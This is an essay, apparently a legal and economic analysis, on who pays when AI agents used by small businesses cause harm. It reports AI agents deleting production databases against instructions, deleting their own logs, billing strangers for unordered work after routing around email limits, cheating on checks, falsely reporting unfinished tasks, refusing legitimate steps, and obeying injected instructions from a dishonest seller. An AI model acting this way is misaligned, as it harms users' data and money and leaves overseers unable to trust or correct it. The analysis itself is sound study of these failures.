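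The written rule could even count against PocketOS. It suggests the company foresaw destructive commands, and a court might ask why it relied on a written instruction to prevent them. Crane's best answer is that he didn't know the agent could delete anything. He says Railway didn't warn him how much the token could do, and that he would never have stored it if he had known.

PocketOS left the token where the agent could read it but did not connect it to the agent, so Brinsa slightly overstates the case in arguing that the agent never went beyond the access PocketOS had given it. A shopkeeper who leaves the key to the safe in an unlocked drawer has been careless, but she hasn't authorised her cleaner to open the safe. The token is therefore better evidence that PocketOS was negligent than that it authorised the deletion.

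### Who could have prevented the deletion

Brinsa divides responsibility among the developer, the deployer and the user. For the PocketOS incident, that list should also include the cloud host, which had the last chance to stop the deletion.

| Company | What it could have done | Its best defence |
|---|---|---|
| PocketOS, the deployer | Kept the token away from the agent and a recent backup with another company | Railway didn't make the token's powers clear |
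| Anysphere, the application provider (Cursor) | Made the agent ask before sending a deletion request | The customer chose what the agent could reach and accepted the risk in its terms |
| Anthropic, the model developer | Trained the model to stop and ask when it was unsure | It chose neither the agent's tools nor the files it could read |
| Railway, the cloud host | Delayed the deletion or asked for confirmation | The request carried a valid token |

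The case against Railway looks strongest. A customer who deleted a volume by hand on Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it, but a deletion requested by a program took effect at once. Railway evidently knew that customers delete things by mistake, and it had already built a way to reverse those deletions. Its chief executive told Crane that what happened "1000% shouldn't be possible". After the incident, the company extended the 48-hour delay to requests from programs. To Tom's Hardware, Railway's post appeared to admit some culpability.

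American courts normally don't admit a repair made after an accident as proof of negligence, so that later change would be of limited use to Crane. The rule exists so that companies aren't afraid to fix hazards. The delay on the website is better evidence because it existed beforehand.

Crane and Railway disagree about the tokens. Crane says every Railway token carried full powers. Abdelwahab says customers could already limit a token to a single project or environment, but concedes that the easiest route produced one with more access than the job needed. Both may be partly right, because the limits Abdelwahab describes mostly restrict where a token works rather than what it can do there. A narrower token might not have saved the data, since managing the live service's web addresses presumably required access to the live environment, where the database was.

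Crane faults Anysphere for how it advertised Cursor as well as how it designed it. He quotes documentation that promised guardrails to stop commands that could "alter or destroy production environments". He also says that in December 2025 a Cursor employee acknowledged a critical bug in a mode meant to stop the agent from making changes. An earlier warning like that would help him argue gross negligence and so get past the liability cap, but one bug in a different feature is probably not enough.

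Crane left the question of Anthropic's responsibility for a later post. He stressed that he had paid for the most capable model available because he expected people to say he should have bought a better one. That is a fair answer, and it also suggests that a better model is a poor substitute for limiting what the agent can access.

Any damages PocketOS received would probably be reduced. Crane himself quotes Railway's documentation as saying that wiping a volume deletes all its backups, and PocketOS had no other copy less than three months old.

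### Replit and the code freeze

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software entrepreneurs' community SaaStr, was building an app with Replit's coding agent. He had told it not to change any code without permission, according to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025). The agent deleted the app's live database anyway, during what Lemkin called a "code and action freeze". Fortune (2025) reports that the database held records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies.

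Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable". NDTV reports that he promised Lemkin a refund and an investigation. The data turned out to be recoverable here too, according to an article quoted in the Spanish blog post *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos* ("When AI deletes your database"). Lemkin lost some days of work and much of his trust in the product, but there is no report that he made a legal claim.

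According to the same post, Lemkin had built the app entirely on Replit, using Replit's agent and a database that Replit hosted. Replit was therefore both the application provider and the cloud host. The agent could reach the live database because Replit had designed the product that way, not because Lemkin had left a password where the agent could find it.

Masad's proposed fixes support this reading. He said Replit was working to separate test databases from live ones and developing a mode in which the agent could only discuss plans. Without these, Lemkin's freeze seems to have been only a request typed to the agent. A founder in his position has a much better argument than Crane does that the provider was at fault, because he had said what he wanted and had little technical means to enforce it, though he could have kept his own copy of the data.

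### The support bot that invented a rule

Anysphere was itself the deployer in an earlier incident. In April 2025, some Cursor customers were being logged out whenever they switched devices, and wrote to ask why. eWeek reports that an AI bot signing as "Sam" told one of them that Cursor allowed "one device per subscription as a core security feature", but Cursor had no such policy.

The reply spread among programmers online, and some users said they were cancelling their subscriptions, according to Fortune. Michael Truell, one of Anysphere's founders, publicly corrected the reply. Particle.news' *Cursor AI's Support Bot Hallucination Leads to User Cancellations* adds that he announced refunds, that a bug on slow connections had caused the logouts, and that the company now labels AI-written support replies.

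The instructions Anysphere gave the bot aren't public. To do the damage, the bot needed only permission to send emails without a person checking them. The harm was in the message itself, so the precautions that would have saved PocketOS's database, such as a narrower token or a delay on deletions, would not have helped. Anysphere could have made the bot quote only from published policies or pass unfamiliar questions to a person. Because it chose to let the bot answer alone and under a human name, most of the fault seems to be Anysphere's, whichever company trained the model.

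Anysphere also bore most of the cost, through refunds and lost subscriptions. No customer appears to have sued. A customer who had bought a second subscription because of the email would have had a claim much like Moffatt's against Air Canada, but one who cancelled had probably lost very little.

### Agents that run up bills

Several reports from 2026 describe agents that spent money rather than deleting data. The largest figure, $78,000, comes from *OpenAI Agent Spends $78,000 Unsupervised, Deletes Logs* (Cross, 2026). On 10 July, a user with no spending limit asked OpenAI's coding agent Codex to check part of an app's design. According to Cross, the agent started 826 further tasks, switched to a more capable model without asking, and moved on to server and release work. The figure is also one of the least certain, because it is an estimate and Cross identifies neither the user nor whoever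 paid.

Under OpenAI's terms, a founder with that bill would start from a weak position. Her best argument would be that she had picked one model and the product had changed it. This could be hard to prove, because the agent reportedly deleted most of its own logs.

A smaller bill from May is more fully documented. An operator gave an agent access to an Amazon Web Services (AWS) account and set it to scan DN42, a network that hobbyists run for practice. The agent rented five large servers for a job that a $10-a-month server could have done. When the setup failed, it tried again, adding more machines with each attempt. Cross (2026) reports in *AI Agent Blows $6,531 AWS Bill Scanning DN42 Hobby Network* that the bill reached $6,531.30 in about a day and that AWS later reduced it to $1,894. The operator also asked the hobbyists for donations.

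AWS gave up 71% of the bill, apparently as a goodwill gesture. The operator seems to have been a private person rather than a business, but a founder could easily make the same mistake. In a message, the operator's side reportedly argued for a refund on the ground that the agent, not a human, had made the mistake. Air Canada's similar argument about its chatbot had failed two years earlier.

Warnings about spending may come too late to help. Wiggers writes in *AI Agents with Cloud Credentials Are Outrunning Billing Guardrails* that cloud bills run roughly a day behind an agent's spending. He also mentions a three-person agency that received a $14,000 AWS bill for one day, but attackers who had stolen its access keys ran up that bill. The agency can say that the use was unauthorised, while the owner of a runaway agent would find that hard to claim.

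A prepaid balance doesn't cap an agent's spending if it refills automatically. *The token wallet that refilled itself* (Churchill, 2026) describes how Branden Jenkins, who runs the billing-software company Maxio, gave an agent a prepaid balance for AI use that charged his card another $1,000 whenever it ran out. He discovered over dinner that the agent had wasted $1,000, which he called "pretty annoying" in *This CEO caught his AI agent wasting $1,000 in tokens* (Lichtenberg, 2026). The same setting could ruin a founder with thin margins.

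### How far to trust the reports

Much of the detail in these stories comes from the person who suffered the loss, and some comes from the agent. For that reason, The Verge advised readers of *PocketOS maker says an AI agent "deleted our production database"* to treat the details with caution. When asked why it did something, a model writes a plausible explanation that may not match the actual cause. PocketOS's case is better supported than most because Railway, which had good reason to dispute Crane's version, confirmed the request and the token.

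Later retellings can add errors. Cross names the blogger Lan Tian as the operator of the DN42 agent, but he was a member of the network who watched the incident and described it in *AI Agent Bankrupted Their Operator While Trying to Scan DN42*. The AI-generated summary in the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) records "significant data loss", although Railway recovered the data. Adding up losses from entries like this would give too high a total.

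The people involved may also disagree about whether AI was to blame. In October 2026 an agent with access to a production server reportedly deleted the finished season of a Swedish television show, and the backup failed, so the editors had to start again from the raw footage. The broadcaster, TV4, investigated and blamed "the human factor", according to Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release*. The agent could have deleted the season and a person could still be to blame, since someone presumably gave the agent its access. FTC Chairman Ferguson would probably agree with TV4.

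A founder's account of how well AI runs the business needs as much checking as an account of how it failed. In April 2026 The New York Times profiled Medvi, a telehealth company with two employees that reportedly made $401 million in sales in 2025, largely from weight-loss drugs, as Moneywise recounts in *A $1.8 billion AI startup with just 2 employees*. The newspaper substantially changed the article after readers pointed out that Medvi was facing legal and regulatory action, according to Harrison Dupré in *New York Times Makes Substantial Changes to Article*.

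Journalists also pick the dramatic cases. The PocketOS headlines gave the time in seconds, and so did the headline of Fadilpašić's *'I broke something'* (2026), about an agent that deleted 48,000 files. A bot that wrongly promises a customer £40 doesn't make the news, even if it does so every week. Published incidents therefore probably overrepresent deletions and huge bills, and leave out most of the small errors that customers and owners settle between themselves.

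These reports also don't show how often agents fail. If about 900,000 one-person businesses in the United States use agents, as the rough estimate from the Chase and Bluehost figures suggests, ten published incidents a year would be one for every 90,000 businesses. The true rate could be a thousand times higher, because nobody knows how many owners keep quiet. To measure the rate, someone has to give a known number of agents the same job and count the failures.

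## Experiments with agents that trade and run businesses

Researchers have measured agents' failures in simulations and in tests with real money and members of the public. The results could be used in court as evidence of what a business should have expected its agent to do.

### Fifteen businesses that all lost money

Andon Labs, a start-up that tests AI agents by having them run businesses, launched 15 real online businesses on 30 November 2026. Each lost between $18 and $503, according to the company's *Make Me a Million-Bench*. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that three current models ran five businesses each, and that every business had $1,000, a bank account and a debit card. The agents chose what to sell, such as permit reports for builders or same-day funeral programmes. They had to deliver within 24 hours, make refunds easy and send no unsolicited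 sales messages.

| Model | Sales | Average loss per business | How it dealt with other people |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0 | $89 | Refused to accept websites' terms for a business; turned away paying customers |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 11 | $203 | Refused to enter a false birth date on a form |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 1 | $256 | Twice entered invented birth dates; promised customers things it did not yet have |

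The losses don't include the cost of running the models. They are a poor measure of the agents' ability, though, because few human founders would make a profit in 77 hours either.

The last column matters more for liability. A customer who hears from a shop's agent that an item is available has no reason to doubt it, so the shop would probably have to supply the item or pay damages. A founder who used Gemini 4 Neon after this trial would find it hard to argue that such a promise was unforeseeable. But Faisal doesn't say how many such promises the model made, and five businesses would be too few to give a reliable rate.

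GPT-6.2 Astra avoided some of these risks by doing very little. It asked for human help 21 times and spent only $65 per business on advertising. A founder can apparently have an agent that never commits her to anything, but it may not make any sales.

### Invoices for work nobody had ordered

*7 AI models ran real businesses* (Bottleneck Labs, September 2026) describes a trial with looser instructions that went much worse. Bottleneck Labs gave each of seven models $300, an unlocked computer, an email address and a payments account, with the instruction "Make as much money as you can, starting now." After 72 hours, the models had sent 2,797 emails and earned nothing from customers.

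Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 set up a service that checked publicly available code. When its email provider limited its messages, it bought a subscription to a second provider, which temporarily blocked it after another 113 emails. It then used the payment company Stripe, which automatically emails invoices to customers. The agent sent strangers 50 invoices for work they had not ordered, ranging from $49 to $599 and totalling $12,350. Grok 4.5 used the same workaround to bill strangers $81. It had also collected job seekers' addresses from an online forum, and one job seeker complained of getting about three emails a day. Bottleneck Labs stopped both agents and cancelled the invoices.

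A founder whose agent sent invoices for work nobody ordered would be in trouble with regulators as well as the recipients, because such invoices are likely to mislead a reasonable consumer. She would also find it hard to call the invoices unforeseeable, because she would have told the agent to make money by any means and given it a way to bill people.

The experiment also shows a weakness in the advice to limit an agent's access, because each email limit applied to only one service and the agent moved to another. To prevent the invoices, the founder would have had to remove the agent's permission to send them or require her approval for each one. Andon Labs' rule against unsolicited messages would have forbidden most of what the agent did, but the two trials used different models, so the rule may not explain why the later trial went better.

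### A shop with a lease and staff

Since spring 2026, Andon Labs has also let an agent run Andon Market, a physical shop in San Francisco. Stan (2026), in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*, reports that the company signed a three-year lease and gave the agent, which it calls Luna, $100,000 and a corporate card. Luna, which runs on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, chose the stock, set the prices and hired the staff. By August the shop had made sales but no profit, and it was still losing money a month later, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026).

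One of its early errors resembled the brake order, judging by the headline of Bloomberg's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026). The surplus is an annoyance for a company that set aside $100,000 for an experiment, but the same mistake could use up a small shop's cash for the season.

Before the dismissal in Stan's headline, Luna had written an attendance policy and then lost track of it, while one worker came late to 17 of 23 shifts. Andon Labs' staff eventually told the agent to look up its policy and consider whether the worker was still suitable. Luna recommended dismissal, and people at the company reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. According to Stan, the workers are legally employees of Andon Labs, so the company would have to answer any employment claim.

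For a small employer, a policy the agent forgets is a bigger legal risk than a harsh one. If an agent ignores a rule for months and then applies it to one person, that person can ask why it wasn't applied to anyone else, which is how many discrimination claims start. An agent that forgets its own attendance policy could also forget the owner's refund policy. A founder takes a foreseeable risk by relying on a months-old instruction about refunds and never checking whether the agent still follows it.

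Experts watched both companies' trials and could step in. A solo founder would probably have found out about the invoices from angry recipients, perhaps days later. But the experimenters gave their agents more freedom than a careful owner would, so their results are a poor guide to how often a well-restricted agent causes harm.

### Why a good score in a simulation proves little

Simulations are cheaper and easier to repeat. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, a model starts with $500 and runs a simulated vending machine for a year, finding suppliers, ordering by email and setting prices. Some suppliers overcharge or send goods other than those they promised, and reliable ones can go out of business. On the September 2026 leaderboard, GPT-6 Astra finished the simulated year with an average of $15,514.70 over five runs. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, sold nothing in the November trial with real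 customers.

That comparison isn't quite fair, since a year is much longer than 77 hours. A simulation can also go wrong when the model recognises it. That happened with Claude Fable 5.2, according to 新智元's Chinese report *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026) (roughly, "AI runs a vending machine for a year, Claude guesses it's an exam and comes 12th"). The model recalled details of a paper about the test. It treated a supplier's collapse as a trap and a customer's complaint as an exam question, and it placed orders too small to get wholesale prices. In the real trial later that month, the same model made 11 of the 12 sales.

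An agent's score in a simulated shop is therefore rather weak evidence of how much care its application provider took, whether the provider cites a high score or a claimant cites a low one. The founder would do better to test her agent on questions her own customers have asked, which a model is unlikely to recognise as a test.

### Cheating rates and the choice of model

The best figures on how models differ come from the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public tracker that the AI security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026. It reports how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. Cheating includes fooling the software that checks the work and crossing a boundary the agent should have respected. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in shared storage. It deleted a large file that another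 team was still using and finished without filing a report. The deletion of the shop's database was a very similar failure.

The figures below for the Claude and Grok models and Gemini 3.8 Flash appear in InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian report on the tracker.

| Model | Share of runs in which the agent cheated |
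|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen (Google) | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 (SpaceXAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

If an agent did 50 such tasks a day, a rate of 0.8% would mean an incident every two or three days, and a rate of 62.8% would mean about 31 a day. A real shop should see far fewer, because Gray Swan presumably chose tasks where an agent has something to gain by cheating, and it has little to gain when answering an email about a late parcel.

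The ranking is more useful than the rates. A founder who builds her own agent can look it up in a few minutes. If she picks a model near the bottom and lets it delete records unsupervised, a claimant could reasonably argue that she ignored a public warning. That argument is much weaker for incidents before December 2026, when most public safety figures still came from developers. A founder who subscribes to a finished agent may not know which model it uses, so the criticism would fall on the application provider that chose it.

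Even the best current models don't match a competent assistant at office work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that the research group Epoch AI tried six models on its own work tasks and none met the group's standard for an employee.

A provider that sells an agent with permission to delete data will also find it hard to claim that it had never heard of agents taking destructive actions. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* has gathered 3,607 public complaints about agents, and its software classed 622 of them as reports of destructive actions. Nobody has verified the complaints, and they can't be used to estimate a failure rate.

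### Approval by a person or by another agent

A founder without staff may want one agent to check another. Anthropic tried this in 2025 in a small shop that its model Claude ran in the company's offices. After the first phase, Anthropic concluded that the agent made too many mistakes to run the shop successfully. *Project Vend* (2025) describes the second phase, in which a new "chief executive" agent had to approve financial decisions. This agent granted requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them. Both agents ran on the same model, and Anthropic thought they shared many blind spots. The models are now old, so these failures are mainly of historical interest.

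The two agents were also ready to agree to a contract fixing the price of onions for January, until an employee told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. On another occasion the shopkeeper, which had no authority to hire anyone, began negotiating to hire a security guard at $10 an hour, below California's minimum wage. A person caught each of these mistakes.

A checklist helped more than the second agent did. Anthropic made the shopkeeper agent look up prices and delivery times before quoting them, and its promises became more realistic. This precaution is easy to add, so a founder whose agent quotes delivery dates without checking them would struggle to explain why she left it out.

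Newer evidence also suggests that rejection by an AI reviewer may not stop bad conduct from spreading. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six leading models. The agents did tasks with automatic checks and could see a shared record of their teammates' work. When the record was empty, 33% cheated in the first round. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat that had passed, 94% cheated too. Even when an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% cheated. The habit also carried over to new work, where the cheating rate was 70% among agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat and 32% among those that had seen an empty record.

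Few one-person shops run teams of agents on coding problems, so the percentages may not apply to them. But a founder might have one agent for refunds and another for stock, both reading the same notes. If she catches the refund agent marking unanswered complaints as resolved and leaves those entries in the notes, she has been warned that the stock agent may make a similar error. A court could find the second error foreseeable even if the first was not.

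An owner also can't rely on an agent's own account of its work. In *Agents of Chaos*, from February 2026, about twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to mislead agents that had email accounts and control of their own computers. Some agents obeyed people who weren't their owners, and some reported finishing tasks they hadn't finished. The researchers were looking for weaknesses, so they found more than ordinary customers would. Still, reading only the agent's daily summary is hardly supervision, so an owner should also check the order database or the bank account.

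### What happens when agents bargain

A supplier needs to know whether it can trust an offer from a buyer's agent, and the buyer needs to know whether the agent got a fair price. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested this in December 2025 with 69 of its employees. Claude interviewed each of them about what they wanted to buy and sell, then their agents traded for them without asking for approval. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees later exchanged the goods. Most were satisfied, although one agent bought its owner a snowboard identical to one he already had.

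The sellers in that market could rely on the agents' offers because everyone had agreed beforehand to honour them. In ordinary trade, whether a seller can rely on an agent's offer depends on the law of agency and mistake. Under that law, the owner of the second snowboard would probably have to keep it, since the seller had no way of knowing that he already had one.

Anthropic also ran versions of the market in which some people had a weaker model. For the same item, the stronger model earned $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, or 12% to 13% of the average price of about $20. The people with the weaker model didn't notice, and rated their deals as fair as everyone else did. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively made no significant difference.

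A founder whose cheap agent negotiates badly and pays 12% too much has no claim against the supplier, because overpaying isn't a legal wrong. She might have a claim against the agent's provider if it promised the agent would get her the best price. Otherwise she bears the loss, which she may never discover. The agents in the experiment traded household items among colleagues, so the gap could be wider or narrower with professional suppliers.

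Some of the agents also made things up. One, while arranging a day out with a colleague's dog, invented a detail about moving into a new home. This did no harm, but if a shop's agent invented something about the condition of a second-hand bicycle, the buyer could have a claim for misrepresentation.

Earlier simulations, which used models that are now out of date, found more serious problems. In *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025), Zhu and colleagues had agents bargain over the prices of real products, and some buyers' agents went over their budgets. Such a budget, like the founder's private limit of 100 brake sets, would probably not protect her against the seller.

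Microsoft's *Magentic Marketplace* (2025) simulated a market in which customers' agents dealt with those of restaurants and builders. Many of the customers' agents accepted the first offer they received instead of comparing several. Some models also followed instructions that a dishonest seller had hidden in its messages, and sent that seller all their payments. A founder whose agent was tricked this way would have a good case against the seller, because the seller could not reasonably believe the agent had authority that the seller had obtained by a trick. She could probably also cancel the deal for fraud, though recovering the money could be harder.

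### Whether delegating makes owners less honest

An owner can become less honest when she hands a task to software. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis and colleagues, Nature, 2025) reports 13 experiments with more than 8,000 people, using tasks in which participants could earn more by cheating. In the main task, they earned more for reporting higher die rolls. About 95% were honest when they reported the rolls themselves. When they delegated the reporting to a machine by setting how far it should favour profit over accuracy, only 12% to 16% were honest.

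The researchers also had people and language models carry out written instructions. When told to cheat fully, the models were far more likely than people to obey. Specific prohibitions reduced the models' compliance but usually didn't eliminate it. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones may refuse more often.

Rolling a die for small sums is very different from running a shop. But "maximise sales" is an easy instruction to type, and an owner who types it doesn't have to ask herself whether she wants customers misled. Her state of mind would matter mainly if the FTC sought money from her personally. If she had read complaints about false claims and left the instruction unchanged, she would be in a much worse position than an owner who had only worded it badly. She has also lost a safeguard that employers rarely think about, because a human assistant may refuse to lie for them.

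### Whom people blame

Experiments on blame have mostly dealt with cars and doctors. In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (2020), Awad and colleagues asked people about fatal accidents in which a human and a car shared control. Participants mainly blamed the human or the car if only that one had made an error, but blamed the car less than the human if both had.

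That is worrying for the founder because most of her incidents involve two errors. For example, the agent deleted the database, but she had no recent backup. If jurors think as those participants did, they may put more blame on her than an engineer would. She could try to counter this by explaining what the provider's staff could have done, such as adding a confirmation step, so that jurors compare her with other people instead of with a machine.

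A study of mock jurors suggests that records can hurt an owner as well as help her. Bernstein and colleagues (2025) asked participants about a radiologist who missed a bleed in a patient's brain. The share who sided with the patient was 56% when the case involved no AI and 73% when an AI system had flagged the bleed. An owner who never opened her system's emailed warning about the brake instructions should expect little sympathy. Neither experiment had participants divide damages among a deployer, an application provider and a model developer, so how a jury would divide them for the cyclist's wrist injury is a guess.

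## Economic models of who should pay

Economists judge a liability rule mainly by what it leads people to do before an accident. If the bicycle-parts shop expects to pay for the cyclist's broken wrist, its owner has a reason to test the agent's fitting advice. Economists measure a risk by its expected harm, the size of the harm multiplied by the chance that it happens. A precaution that removes an expected harm of $500 is worth taking if it costs $300, but not if it costs $800. The best rule minimizes the total cost of precautions and expected harm.

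Economists also consider how a rule spreads risk. A $200,000 judgment would ruin many solo founders, but a provider with 100,000 customers could pay one every year by charging each customer $2 a year. But lawsuits are an expensive way to spread risk. The economist Steven Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, cites an American survey in which victims received 42% of what defendants paid. He suggests that the better reason to require people to have insurance or assets is that it encourages them to take care.

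### Who can prevent the harm most cheaply

One approach puts the loss on the least-cost avoider, the party that could have prevented it for the least money. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi developed the idea in 1970. For the brake order, that party is probably the founder, who could have set an order limit in a few minutes. For the deleted database, it is more likely the application provider, because a single confirmation step would protect all its customers. If a model often deletes files it should keep, its developer can fix the fault once for every product built on it.

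The approach works less well when several parties could each have helped prevent the harm. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) warns that if a rule leaves any of them free of liability, that party will spend too little on care. It argues that current law already has this flaw, because a person who approves an agent's last step can be liable while the designer of the faulty memory component is not. In a one-person business, only the founder could have approved that step.

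### When both the provider and the founder can take care

Suppose that incorrect fitting advice could cause a $50,000 injury. The provider can spend $100 per customer to make its agent quote from the manuals. The founder can test the agent's answers, which takes $250 worth of her time. These figures are invented.

| Who takes care | Cost of care | Chance of injury | Expected harm | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
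| Neither | $0 | 2% | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Provider only | $100 | 1.2% | $600 | $700 |
| Founder only | $250 | 1% | $500 | $750 |
| Both | $350 | 0.4% | $200 | $550 |

The total is lowest when both take care, but not every rule leads them to do so:

- **The provider always pays.** It takes care, because spending $100 saves it $400. The founder has no reason to test anything, so the total is $700.
- **The founder always pays.** She tests the answers, the provider does nothing, and the total is $750.
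- **They always split the damages equally.** The provider takes care but the founder doesn't. Her testing would reduce expected harm by $400, but her half of that saving is only $200.
- **Whoever was careless pays.** Both take care, because a careless party would have to pay for the whole injury. The cyclist bears the remaining $200 of expected harm.
- **The provider pays unless the founder was careless.** Both take care again, but now the provider bears the remaining $200.

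Negligence and strict liability can therefore lead to the same amount of care, if a strictly liable provider has a defence when the founder was at fault. They differ in who bears the harm that reasonable care does not prevent. A strictly liable provider must include that $200 in its price, so people stop using agents for jobs where the benefit is smaller than the harm. Under negligence the price leaves it out and, as Shavell (1986) notes in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, people then do too much of a risky activity even if they do it carefully.

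Negligence also requires a court to work out what each party did and what better care would have cost. That may be impossible when the fault lies somewhere inside a language model. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) considers truly strict liability a workable answer in such cases, and notes that American product liability has moved back towards negligence for design defects.

In theory, the liability rule matters less between two businesses that have a contract, because they can agree that whoever can prevent the harm more cheaply will pay for it. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) leaves the split between the model's developer and the company offering the AI system to contract law, because both are probably corporations that can negotiate such terms. A solo founder, however, usually has to accept the provider's standard terms.

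### When the owner cannot pay

All these calculations assume that the liable party can pay. Shavell's 1986 paper shows what happens when it can't. An owner with $30,000 treats a liability of $100,000 exactly like one of $30,000, because she can't lose more than she has. In his model, she chooses her spending on care, x, to minimise

x + p(x) · min(H, A)

Here p(x) is the chance of harm at that level of care, H is the size of the harm, A is the value of her assets, and min(H, A) is the smaller of H and A. The total cost, including the victim's, is x + p(x) · H, so she takes the right amount of care only if her assets are enough to cover the harm.

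Suppose a $2,000 precaution cuts the yearly chance of a $200,000 harm from 5% to 1%. It reduces expected harm by $8,000, from $10,000 to $2,000, so it is worth its cost. But an owner who can lose at most $30,000 reduces her own expected payment by only $1,200, from $1,500 to $300, so she skips it. The precaution pays for itself only if she has at least $50,000 to lose, because the four-point drop in risk then saves her at least $2,000.

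Those figures assume strict liability. Under negligence, an owner who takes the precaution owes nothing if the harm happens anyway, so she saves 5% of her assets instead of 4%, and the break-even falls to $40,000. In Shavell's general model, too, negligence leads owners to take proper care at lower levels of wealth than strict liability does.

The result depends partly on whether care requires effort or money. Shavell assumed effort. When care requires money, it uses up assets the owner might lose anyway, and *On the Judgment Proof Problem* finds that strict liability then leads to more care than negligence. In this example, though, the break-even under strict liability drops only to $49,500, still above the $40,000 for negligence.

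An owner with few assets may also use an agent whose expected harm exceeds its value to her. If the agent is worth $5,000 a year to her, she will use it without the precaution, because her expected payment is only $1,500. The expected harm is $10,000, so everyone together is $5,000 worse off. With the precaution, care and expected harm would cost $4,000 in total, leaving a gain of $1,000.

The model somewhat understates what a solo founder has to lose. She can be personally liable for her own carelessness even if she has a company, so A may include her savings and her home. She also risks her reputation and her income. The problem is most serious for severe injuries and for founders who sell agents to other businesses, because one fault could then harm hundreds of people. It matters much less for the refund, which she can afford.

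An owner with ample assets may still expect to pay too little for harm, because some of those who cause harm never face a claim. *Disappearing Defendants v. Judgment Proof Injurers* (Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan) distinguishes this proportional reduction in liability from the cap that low assets create. If only one customer in ten pursues a £40 refund, the shop expects to pay £4 per broken promise, however rich it is. Higher damages could correct that, but they have no effect on an owner who already stands to lose everything.

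A contractual cap affects a provider much as low assets affect a founder. In the earlier example of a $60,000 deletion, the $1,200 cap replaces A in the formula, however rich the provider is.

Larger companies can also exploit the problem by giving risky work to firms that could never pay for the harm. *Liability and organizational choice* (2002) models this strategy and finds that it can raise the company's own liability costs, because a nearly insolvent contractor takes so little care. Oil companies contracted out less after the Exxon Valdez spill. A retailer that hands its customer service to a one-person agency running AI agents might also increase its own liability costs.

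### Ways to make a small owner take care

An owner with $30,000 would seldom buy enough insurance voluntarily, because 85% of the premium for covering the whole $200,000 harm would pay for losses that she could not have paid herself. Lawmakers could make the insurance compulsory, require a minimum amount of capital, or make someone else pay what she can't. The table below shows how each option would affect the owner whose agent is worth $5,000 a year, assuming strict liability and an insurer that charges exactly the expected cost.

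| Rule | What the owner does | Gain or loss to everyone |
|---|---|---|
| No extra rule | Uses the agent without the precaution | Loss of $5,000 |
| Full insurance, insurer can see her precautions | Takes the precaution and pays a $2,000 premium | Gain of $1,000 |
| Full insurance, insurer can't see them | Gives up the agent, because the premium is $10,000 | None |
| Minimum capital of $50,000 | Can't use the agent | None |
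| Provider pays the shortfall and can check her precautions | Takes the precaution and pays $1,700 more for the agent | Gain of $1,000 |
| Provider pays the shortfall but can't check them | Gives up the agent, because it costs $8,500 more | None |

#### Compulsory insurance

Compulsory insurance works well when the insurer can see how careful the owner is. Taking the precaution then cuts her premium from $10,000 to $2,000, so she has as much reason to do so as an owner who could pay for all the harm.

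Compulsory insurance can make harm more likely if the insurer can't see whether the owner takes precautions. Suppose an owner has $60,000 and her agent is worth $12,000 a year to her. Without insurance, she takes the precaution because it saves her an expected $2,400. With full cover, she pays a $10,000 premium whether or not she takes it, so she stops, and the chance of harm rises from 1% to 5%.

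Laws of this kind usually let an owner count her own assets towards the required amount, which leaves her with something to lose. But the premium can still reduce her care slightly. An owner with $51,000 would take the precaution without insurance. If she has to buy insurance to make up the rest of a required $200,000, the premium is about $1,500 even if she is careful. That leaves her with less than $50,000 to lose, so she skips the precaution.

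Insurers might fairly easily observe some of the care a business takes with an AI agent. Shavell thinks they can check a safety device more easily than a person's behaviour, and a spending limit or a database key that can't delete records is much like a safety device. An insurer's software could read those settings every day, but it would be harder to tell whether the founder reads the logs. The checks have to be automatic, because an insurer can't spend $1,000 inspecting a shop that pays a $2,000 premium. Some insurers already sell AI cover, but compulsory cover would need standard checks that a one-person business could pass without hiring an auditor.

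#### Minimum capital

A capital requirement doesn't weaken anyone's reason to take care, because owners still have their own money at stake. But it shuts out people who could have used an agent safely. In Shavell's model, a requirement is worthwhile only if the average user would gain less from the activity than the expected harm when nobody takes care. Even then, the best requirement is lower than the harm itself.

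For solo founders this is a blunt rule. A founder with $30,000 may be more careful than one with $300,000, and lawmakers would be excluding her because of her bank balance. Shavell finds that the best insurance requirement is always better than the best capital requirement if insurers can observe care. If they can't, either may be better. (Delaware, like most US states, requires no minimum capital to form a company.)

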